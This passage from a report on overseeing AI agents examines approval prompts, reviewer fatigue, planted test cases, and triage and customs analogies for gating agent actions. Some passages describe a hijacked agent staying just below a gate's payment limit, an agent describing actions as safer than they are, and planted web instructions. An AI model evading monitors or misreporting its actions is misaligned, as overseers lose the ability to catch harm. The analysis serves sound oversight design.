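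The two percentages don't measure the same thing, however. People reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous, and most of the commands they approve are presumably harmless. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by putting a dangerous step into some plans and counting how many people notice it.

Survey evidence also suggests that people scrutinise some parts of an agent's work much more than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for, problems that are easier to see in a plan or finished code than in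 a single command.

In a non-representative sample, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Warning people about the dangers may therefore not be enough to make them review carefully. However, the difference could also arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

These findings support prompts that describe an action's effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action. A prompt could say "deletes 214 files, no backup" above the command itself. Approving a plan can't replace these prompts, because the agent may write a sensible plan and then read a web page that contains planted instructions.

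### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the reviewer's job. In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment to examine it, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

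A searcher can miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory calls the ability to tell the two apart sensitivity, and the amount of evidence required the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarer targets made people require considerably more evidence but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The average shift in criterion may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

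A change in the criterion alone could produce Wolfe's miss rates. Suppose, for example, that the evidence from images is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for images without a target and 3 for images with one.

| Criterion | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 4% | 10% |
| 1.52 | 7% | 6.4% |
| 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

If targets appear in 1% of images and the searcher wants only to minimize errors, the best criterion is 3.03, which misses half the targets. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio of 10,000 to 50 used earlier, the best criterion is 1.27. Reluctance to raise the alarm is therefore appropriate when both errors are equally bad, but not in the review of dangerous actions.

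Feedback can make the reluctance worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was no target. A developer gets similar feedback each time an approved command causes no trouble.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead argue, based on an experiment with 60 people, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts could help even if reviewers' criteria stay the same.

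A gate can counter the low-prevalence effect by removing harmless cases. In the earlier example, the gate raised the share of harmful actions from 0.1% of all actions to about 8% of the reviewer's queue. That may still be too low, because untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. With a tenth as many false alarms, almost half of the queue would be harmful, close to the 50% prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed only 7% of targets. False alarms may therefore make the reviewer miss more harmful actions, in addition to taking up time.

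The size of the benefit is uncertain because working out what a command does is quite different from finding a weapon in a picture. Also, in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, much more often than harmful actions appear in an unfiltered stream.

### A direct test of fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested shorter queues on 113 people with no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

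One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 actions, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the person. People in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | Model filters first | Sets rules first |
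|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model's filter saved time, but people didn't review the remaining actions any better. With 34 people in the first group and 44 in the second, the difference between 59.6% and 53.9% could easily be chance. The test is also weak evidence about long sessions where dangerous actions are rare. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much, and unwanted actions already made up 39% of the prompts in the first group, so the filter had no low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare) to correct.

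The third group did worst because most people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also recruited extra people only for this group, so people weren't assigned to groups entirely at random.

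People in the first group stopped a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts stated in plain words what the action would do, including the recipient or the amount, and unwanted actions were common. Both probably helped, although the people, tasks and dangers also differed.

### Fictitious threats in real luggage

Airport screeners search for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was fictitious. The system also records how many of these threats each screener finds, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training.

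Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed the students where the T was after they answered. The students then found more of the real Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, planting raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter.

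When all the planted targets were one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often, but planting didn't make them look at more items. A further experiment suggests that planting works because it makes targets seem more common, and that the feedback isn't the main cause.

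Evidence from other studies is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that planted threats can also look artificial, which could make them less useful.

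### Planted errors and limits on load

Anthropic's study used much the same technique as the airports. An operator could use it continuously by occasionally showing reviewers an invented request, recording their answer and making sure the request is never executed. Production logs can't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were harmful.

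An operator would have to plant 24 harmful requests a day to raise the share of harmful cases in the earlier queue of 109 alarms to about a quarter. Reviewing them would take eight minutes a day at twenty seconds each. Planting fewer would still let the operator measure the reviewer's detection rate, but more slowly. If the operator planted one on each of 20 working days and the reviewer caught 14, or 70%, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 48% and 85%. With 24 a day over the same 20 days, a 70% result would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

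The experiment with two letters suggests that the planted requests need to cover every type of harm that matters. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted password leaks may get no better at noticing a fraudulent refund. The requests also have to fit the task, since a command to delete a database during a spelling correction is too easy to spot. This method suits a security team that reviews actions all day better than a developer at a terminal, because each planted request adds another interruption to the developer's work.

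Planted errors can also help set a limit on each reviewer's load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes such limits and warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". An operator could vary the number of cases per hour and set the limit below the point where reviewers begin to miss more planted errors. The operator also needs a rule for actions beyond the limit. Letting them run without review keeps the reviewer alert but leaves those actions unchecked, so irreversible ones should wait for review.

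Reviewers' standards may also drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the period to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers mostly comment on problems. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, as one would also expect if only the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and they suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Planting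 errors in the code would show more directly whether the reviewers had begun to miss faults.

### The case against relying on a person, and the reasons to keep one

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop isn't enough to oversee an agent. The person also needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. Passi and Singh find that developers tend to provide approval prompts and stop buttons, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

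Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare the movement of a group of flies with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers found the error only when they checked the agent's steps.

Examining an agent's steps can take far longer than a prompt allows. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Passi and Singh also argue that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent, which fits the research on rare targets.

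They want to keep people in the review process because they expect agents to keep failing. They also want users to be able to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it, and organisations to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. These proposals are sensible, but the fieldwork doesn't measure how many more failures reviewers would catch with these changes.

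Given Anthropic's figures, it is reasonable to drop human approval for routine commands where a good classifier exists, but not for every action. A classifier can only infer what the user wanted, and auto mode's known misses often came from mistaking a vague request for consent. In those cases a person supplies information as well as judgment. An operator also needs someone who can answer for the decision and change the rules when the classifier keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, though its study suggests they would have to review them much more carefully than most testers did.

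Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the oversight of high-risk systems to be effective. People must be able to understand the system's limits and override its output, and the article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. This duty would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not most coding agents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

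Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It lets oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an operator can use tiers. But an operator whose reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds would struggle to show that their oversight is effective. Results from regular tests with planted errors would be much better evidence than a log of approvals.

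## Triage in emergency departments and trauma care

Hospitals have sorted patients by risk for decades. They usually find out later how ill each patient was, whereas most operators of AI agents never learn how risky an action was. The sorting itself is as uncertain as it is for agents, because the triage nurse who assesses arriving patients can't see a torn spleen or a clot in the lung. The nurse has a few minutes to decide who can wait, and relies on signs such as breathing, pulse and skin colour.

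Most American triage nurses use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that two emergency physicians developed in 1998. It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it.

### Four steps

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order and stops early if the patient is clearly in danger.

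| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? | If yes, level 1 |
| B | Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 |
| C | How many kinds of resources will the patient need? | Two or more: level 3. One: level 4. None: level 5 |
| D | Are the vital signs outside the limits for the patient's age? | If yes, reconsider the level |

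Step A covers treatments such as help with breathing or emergency drugs, but not tests, so needing an urgent brain scan for a possible stroke doesn't by itself put a patient at level 1. Step B depends more on judgment. It covers patients who are stable but could quickly get worse, such as someone with chest pain that might be a heart attack, or a cancer patient with a fever during chemotherapy.

At step C, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources doctors will need to decide where the patient goes next. Two blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two, and tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions count as none. Because the nurse already considers these patients stable, she sorts them by expected work instead of danger, which helps send the quick cases to a faster area. A review queue for agents could similarly use danger to decide whether an action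 waits for a person, and the expected effort of reviewing it to decide which person gets it.

Step D checks the first three steps. Adults are outside the limits if their heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, their breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute, or their blood oxygen is below 92%.

In one of the handbook's cases, a 28-year-old woman arrives with general abdominal pain. She needs no immediate life-saving treatment but will probably need blood tests and a scan, which puts her at level 3. Then the nurse measures a heart rate of 120, 22 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 92/50. Her last period was eight weeks ago. Together these facts suggest that she has a ruptured pregnancy outside the womb and is bleeding internally, so the nurse moves her to level 2.

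The nurse could have reached level 2 earlier. The handbook lists a possible pregnancy outside the womb among the high-risk situations at step B, and the missed period was already a clue. But the handbook also cites research in which nurses were only about 43% accurate at step B. Step D therefore gives the nurse a second chance, using measurements that don't depend on whether the nurse suspected the right illness. A gate for agents can have the same structure, with a few fixed limits on amount or destination that apply after a model judges an action safe.

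A vital sign beyond the limits prompts the nurse to reconsider the triage level but doesn't automatically change it. Another woman in the handbook, who has abdominal pain and vomiting, stays at level 3 with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs. The Emergency Nurses Association recommends level 2 for a 72-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who has an infected cat bite, a fast pulse and fast breathing. Her lung disease could explain both signs, so a nurse might leave her at level 3, but she takes steroids, which can weaken the body's visible response to infection.

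### Patients who can't describe their symptoms

Much of triage relies on what patients report, and some can't report anything. If a patient is confused and nobody knows their history, the nurse should assume the confusion is new and assign level 2. If the cause turns out to be long-standing dementia, the patient has been overtriaged, but the opposite assumption could leave someone with dangerously low blood sugar in the waiting room.

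Infants can't describe their symptoms, so triage relies on measurements instead. A baby under 28 days old with a temperature above 38°C is assigned to at least level 2, however well the baby looks. The limits for heart rate and breathing rate change with age. In another of the handbook's cases, a 15-month-old with diarrhoea sits quietly on the mother's lap and seems to belong at level 3. But the child's heart rate of 158 and breathing rate of 42 breaths a minute are both too high for that age, so the child moves to level 2.

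Older patients are harder to triage because their vital signs can mislead too. Beta blockers, which are common heart drugs, can keep the pulse slow when blood loss would normally speed it up, and age itself can blunt a fever. The handbook cites research in which nurses undertriaged up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain, and 52.1% of those over 80.

The rule for confused patients calls for more caution when information is missing. Safety Sentry, the guard model described earlier, similarly asks the user when a detail is missing. A gate that scores only the warning signs it finds will give its lowest risk scores to the actions it has the least information about.

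### Reassessment while waiting

Until a doctor or another senior clinician sees a patient, the handbook allows the nurse to raise the patient's level but not to lower it. If someone in the waiting room gets worse, the nurse raises the level and records what changed, why the level changed and what the nurse did about it. A patient who seems better after an hour keeps the original level, since the pain may have eased for a reason other than recovery.

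In a long agent run, a monitor could move the run to a stricter tier as soon as warning signs appeared, but not move it back after an uneventful hour. Behaving normally for 1,000 steps before one harmful action would then not earn an agent looser oversight. However, runs would gradually collect in the strict tiers. This matters less in a hospital because each patient soon sees a doctor. An operator would need some equivalent, such as a person who investigates the run and can clear it.

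The handbook also warns against letting the queue influence a patient's triage level. Nurses in crowded departments had begun to assign levels according to the number of free beds, and colleagues sometimes pressed them to downgrade patients. The fifth edition removed wording at step B that had encouraged this. A level-2 patient may still have to wait, but the record shows that a high-risk patient is waiting. Similarly, if an operator moves an AI agent's payments to a lower tier because the reviewers are busy, the risk remains but no longer appears in the figures.

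### Agreement between nurses

A triage scale is little use if a patient's level depends on which nurse is on duty. Researchers test for this by having two people rate the same patients independently. In Malaysia, for example, Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh (2020) had senior paramedics triage patients again from junior paramedics' records (*Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System*).

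The simplest result is the share of cases on which the raters agree, but chance inflates it. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a large group of Californian hospitals, roughly 61% of patients were level 3, 20% level 4, 17% level 2 and the rest levels 1 and 5. Two nurses who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree on about 45% of patients. If two real nurses with the same proportions agreed on 75%, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.55.

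The same correction applies to the labels in studies of agents. When Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode, a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels (88%) that a model had assigned. If those 50 actions had the same mix of authorised and unauthorised actions as the whole test, chance alone would have produced about 25 agreements, and kappa would be about 0.76, which is good but less impressive than 88% raw agreement.

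Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters can score well and both be wrong. Two nurses trained in the same department may both dismiss dizziness in elderly patients. Two copies of a language model are even more likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

Comparing raters with a doctor's judgment has a similar limit. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared the triage levels assigned by nurses and two AI models with those physicians assigned to the same roughly 1,500 children.

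| Rater | Same level as the physician | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 0.69 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 0.31 |

ChatGPT's result is striking for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, but it measures agreement with physicians, whose first impressions can also be wrong. Overall agreement can also hide the most serious errors. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* describes a study of 500 patients in which the most accurate AI model undertriaged 42.6% of those in the most urgent category, while nurses undertriaged 3.4%. That study also used doctors' opinion as the reference.

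### Five million visits

Researchers can instead compare the triage level with what happened to the patient. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) did this for 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020.

The researchers first had to define the correct triage level using criteria a computer could check against medical records. Five emergency physicians and three nurses sorted drugs, procedures and other events into four grades of severity. A patient at level 3 counted as undertriaged if any intervention from the two most severe grades followed, and as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resources. The team refined these rules on more than 400 records. Clinicians then judged another 200 without seeing the computer's results, and they agreed with those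 results in 96% of cases.

By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is less reassuring among seriously ill patients alone.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Undertriaged visits, as a share of all visits | 3.3% |
| Patients with a critical intervention whom nurses placed in levels 3 to 5 | 34.1% |
| Patients with a life-saving intervention or similar event within an hour, placed below level 1 | 60.9% |
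| The same patients, placed in levels 3 to 5 | 14.1% |

The index therefore had a sensitivity of 65.9%, meaning that nurses put about two-thirds of the critically ill patients in level 1 or 2. The undertriage rate could still be as low as 3.3% because critical illness is rare. The published rates imply that only about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention. Putting every patient in level 3 without assessing them would also have produced an undertriage rate of about 3%.

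An operator of agents could make the same mistake with a much smaller number. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the gate misses half of them, it undertriages 0.05% of all actions but misses 50% of the harmful ones. The operator can learn a good deal about the gate from the second rate but almost nothing from the first.

The last two rows of the table show that the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. Most of the undertriaged patients in the most critical group were at level 2, only one level too low, so they still had priority. The other 14.1% were at levels where a long wait is normal.

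Undertriage also varied by hospital, with a rate three times as high at some departments as at others, although all used the same index. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than white patients. The increase in both errors suggests that nurses' judgments were less accurate for Black patients, because requiring stronger evidence before taking their symptoms seriously would, by itself, be expected to raise undertriage and lower overtriage. A gate could have the same problem with an unfamiliar programming language or type of task, and moving its threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

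Sax and colleagues studied version 4 of the index and caution that their results can't be applied to version 5, released in 2023. They also didn't examine whether undertriaged patients fared worse.

### How the choice of outcome changes the error rate

Studies report very different error rates for the same triage index. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (2026) cites mistriage rates between 14.5% and 33%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between hospitals, and some arises because researchers use different outcomes to judge whether a triage decision was correct.

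A man with diabetes arrives with blood sugar so low that he barely responds, and he is triaged to level 1. A nurse gives him glucose, he recovers within minutes, and he goes home two hours later. Whether level 1 was correct depends on the reference outcome. If that outcome is death or admission to hospital, level 1 was overtriage. If it is the need for life-saving treatment, level 1 was correct. If it is the number of resources used, the answer depends on how many tests the doctor ordered.

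*The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged the index by whether patients went to a critical care unit. By that standard, 1.3% of patients were undertriaged and 65.5% overtriaged, more than twice the overtriage rate in California. The study covered only 145 people, all with chest pain or breathlessness, so it differed from the California data in its patients as well as its outcome measure. Many people with chest pain need urgent attention but turn out not to need critical care, and under this measure, triaging them as urgent is an error.

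A single choice within a definition can also greatly change how many cases are counted. In California, almost 12,000 level-3 visits counted as undertriage because the patient received concentrated glucose, about a fifth of all the cases that Sax and colleagues considered meaningful undertriage. Some of those patients may have arrived with low blood sugar. Others may have developed it while they waited without food, in which case the nurse's first decision was reasonable and the failure came later.

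The triage level can also influence the outcome. A patient at level 2 may get more tests because the level alarms the doctor, and the extra tests then make level 2 look correct. Conversely, if prompt treatment stops an infection from becoming life-threatening, the patient never needs a critical intervention and may look overtriaged.

Agents raise both problems. Reviewers will find more faulty actions in a strict tier partly because they examine every action there. If a monitor stops a deletion in time, a record of actual losses will show none, and the alarm will look unnecessary. An operator should therefore judge the gate by what an action would have done if nobody had intervened. That is hard to establish, but running the command in an isolated copy, as CAPER does, can often reveal it.

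### A randomised trial of a risk score

Researchers have tried to improve triage by training models on medical records, and a team that includes Sax is building such a tool for Kaiser Permanente's nurses, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. Most tests of these tools use old records, which can't show whether staff would follow a model's advice.

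Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised trial at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres. It covered situations where one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. A model estimated four outcomes for each patient from the call notes and answers to standard questions. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest combined score. The dispatcher and the nurses could still choose someone else.

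The ambulance crew then measured the patients' vital signs, and the researchers combined these into a standard score of how ill each patient was. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the worst score.

| Who chose | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Staff without the model's advice | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model's advice | 68.3% |
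| The model's advice, if staff had always followed it | 72.2% |

The advice almost doubled the staff's advantage over chance, from 6.8 percentage points to 12.6. But the evidence is fragile. The trial ended with 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because a researcher needed to finish a doctoral thesis, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues report that a different random seed for filling them in could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers also appear to have tried again when they were randomly assigned no advice, although the trial's software was designed to prevent this from working. The last row of the table comes from an analysis the team hadn't planned.

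The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. This indicator was informative, since the model's choice was correct in 78.5% of the high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the others. But staff hardly used it, following the advice 81.7% of the time when confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low. Reviewers might also ignore a confidence indicator on an agent's approval prompt, unless the system acts on it, for example by approving high-confidence cases automatically.

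For agent oversight, the most useful part of the design is the choice to judge the trial by patients' vital signs on arrival. The model had learned to predict events such as admission to hospital and transport with sirens, which depend partly on decisions by staff. Judging the trial by those events would have given an unfair advantage to a model that had learned the staff's habits. Vital signs on arrival come before those decisions, and the crews who measured them didn't know which patients the model had prioritised.

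Nearly every patient had a score, so 1,245 situations were enough to detect a modest effect. Production incidents at Meta are so rare that a trial of RADAR would need far more cases. Agent operators could run smaller trials by choosing an outcome that every action has, such as an expert's rating of the action's effects in a sandbox.

### Field triage

Ambulance crews face a harder version of the nurse's problem when they decide at the scene whether to drive an injured person past the nearest hospital to a trauma centre, which has surgeons and specialists ready. In Ontario, for example, crews bypass local hospitals if a trauma centre is less than 30 minutes away and the patient meets the field triage criteria, according to *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*.

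Crews following the American guideline used to work through four steps. *Optimising prehospital trauma triage for older adults* describes the 2011 version, in which crews first checked vital signs and consciousness. A systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90, or a breathing rate below 10 or above 29, was enough to justify taking a patient to a trauma centre. Crews then checked for visible injuries that can be dangerous even when vital signs are normal. The last two steps covered how the injury happened and special circumstances such as old age.

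In 2021 an expert panel led by the American College of Surgeons revised the guideline after a systematic review of the evidence. It now has two groups of criteria. The red criteria are injuries, vital signs and mental states that indicate a high risk of serious injury. The yellow criteria indicate a moderate risk and include a fall from more than 10 feet, as *Early Immune Alterations in Adult Patients with Trauma According to Injury Severity* explains. They also allow for the crew's judgment.

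Evidence on sensitivity and specificity (the share of minor cases that a test correctly leaves out) helps separate strong criteria from weak ones. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 injured people have serious injuries, and a crew checks for three signs. Each sign appears in 40% of serious cases and 3% of minor ones, independently of the others. Any one sign alone misses most of the serious cases. But if the crew sends every patient with at least one sign to the trauma centre, it sends 39 of the 50 serious cases, along with 83 people with minor injuries.

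If the criteria also include a weaker sign, such as a certain kind of car crash, that appears in 30% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones, they catch about three more serious cases and send about 173 more minor ones to a trauma centre. That may still be worthwhile if a smaller trauma centre can take these patients, which is a good reason to put such a sign in the yellow group. Designers of gates could grade their rules the same way, by counting the extra false alarms each rule adds for every extra harmful action it catches.

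A criterion also has to be measurable in practice. *Limitations of Blood Pressure Measurements in Pediatric Trauma Patients During Field Triage* explains that earlier versions of the field triage criteria had no age-specific limits for the blood pressure or heart rate of children under 15, partly because ambulance crews had trouble getting accurate readings from children and partly because trauma systems already accepted more overtriage for them. Similarly, a risk signal that works well in a study can be useless for gating an AI agent's actions if it is missing for half of them.

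### Published error targets

The American College of Surgeons says trauma systems should undertriage no more than 5% of seriously injured patients and can accept overtriage of about 25% to 35%. Few operators of AI agents publish comparable targets.

The targets differ so much because the errors have such different consequences. A patient with a bleeding liver may die in a hospital that has no surgeon on duty. A patient with a sprained wrist who goes to a trauma centre loses some time and occupies staff whom someone else may need. If missing a serious injury is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the earlier formula for choosing between running and blocking an action gives a threshold of 1/51, so a crew should choose the trauma centre whenever the chance of serious injury is above about 2%. That is the right decision even though about 49 in 50 patients right at the threshold will turn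 out to have minor injuries.

Trauma systems often miss the undertriage target by a wide margin, especially with older patients. In a 2016 study, Newgard and colleagues found that an earlier version of the national guideline identified only about two-thirds of seriously injured patients. Overtriage was about 12%, low enough that the guideline could have flagged more patients and still met the overtriage target.

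Whether a hospital meets the targets can also depend on how it calculates its error rates. Many hospitals use the Cribari matrix, a table that compares the severity of each patient's injuries with whether the hospital called out its full trauma team. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* uses two versions of it. The usual version divides missed serious cases by all patients who didn't get the full team, and unnecessary call-outs by all call-outs.

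Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 injured patients, of whom 100 have serious injuries. It calls the full team for 75 of the serious cases and 35 of the minor ones.

| | Share of patients of that severity | Cribari matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 25 of 100 serious cases, or 25% | 25 of 890 patients without the team, or 2.8% |
| Overtriage | 35 of 900 minor cases, or 3.9% | 35 of 110 call-outs, or 32% |

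The hospital meets both targets under the matrix, even though it failed to call the full team for a quarter of its seriously injured patients. If it treated another 1,000 people with cuts and bruises without calling the team, its undertriage rate in the matrix would fall to 1.3%, but it would be no better at recognising serious injuries. Any target for agents should therefore specify its denominator.

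### What carries over to agents

Operators of AI agents can also set separate targets for the two errors, but the trauma figures would not suit them. If 5% of injured patients have serious injuries, a system at the limits (5% undertriage, and 35% of minor cases overtriaged) sends about 380 of every 1,000 patients to a trauma centre, and one in eight of those sent needs it. If 10 in 10,000 agent actions are harmful, a system with the same error rates would stop about 3,500 actions to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones, so an agent operator needs a far lower false-positive rate.

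Reassessment also helps less with agents than with patients. Many patients get worse over minutes or hours, so a nurse who checks the waiting room can often catch the change, but an agent's payment goes through immediately.

Medical limits also stay valid for a long time. The normal adult heart rate doesn't change from year to year, so a hospital can rely on studies from a decade ago. But a limit on an agent's actions, such as the number of files it opens, may need new testing with each new model.

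Self-reports are easier to use in medicine than in agent oversight because their errors tend to be less dangerous. Some patients exaggerate their pain in the hope of a shorter wait. The Emergency Nurses Association therefore tells nurses to compare the reported pain with what they observe, and a patient who reports 10 out of 10 for an uncomplicated broken arm can still wait. If the nurse believes an exaggeration, the result is overtriage. An agent trying to finish its task has the opposite incentive, to describe an action as safer than it is, and the result is undertriage if the overseer believes it.

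Patients seldom try to look healthier than they are, though some conceal a pregnancy or what they have taken, and some drugs happen to hide warning signs. A patient with a ruptured spleen doesn't adjust their pulse to 99 to avoid the nurse's limit of 100, but a hijacked agent that knows the limit on payments can stay just below it, as importers and taxpayers also do. Hospitals measure error rates on cases that don't adapt to the rules, so a gate that did equally well in such a test could do much worse against an agent that does adapt.

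## Customs and tax: selecting cases when people know they are being selected

Customs and tax authorities check people who know the facts and may want to hide them. An importer knows what is in a container, and a plumber knows how many customers paid in cash. Both can change what they declare once they learn what triggers an inspection. A hijacked agent poses a similar problem for a gate.

### Four lanes at the border

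Many customs offices use ASYCUDA, software from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. According to UNCTAD's *ASYCUDA Report 2025* (2025), the programme supports more than 100 countries and territories. An importer submits an electronic declaration, and the software assigns it to a lane. Timor-Leste Customs' *Application of Risk Management to Clearance of Goods* (2019) describes four lanes:

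| Lane | What customs officers do | Closest equivalent for an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Nothing | Run and log |
| Blue | Release the goods and check afterwards | Run, then review |
| Yellow | Examine the documents before release | Hold for a quick check |
| Red | Examine the documents and the goods before release | Hold for a full investigation |

Customs officials can base the choice of lane on anything in the declaration, such as the importer, the type of goods, the country of origin and the declared value. An unusually low price per kilogram may mean the importer has understated the value to pay less duty. Officials can also consider the importer's record, as in Timor-Leste, where compliant traders' goods go to the green or blue lane and other traders' goods go to red, yellow or blue.

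The blue lane resembles monitored execution because the work goes ahead without waiting. But a monitor can stop or undo an agent's action while it runs, whereas a customs officer checks a blue-lane shipment after the goods have left. A later check is good enough for unpaid duty, because the importer can still pay it along with a fine, but it would not stop explosives from getting through. An agent has no money to pay for a loss, so an operator who reviews its work only afterwards can recover the loss only by reversing the action or claiming from someone else.

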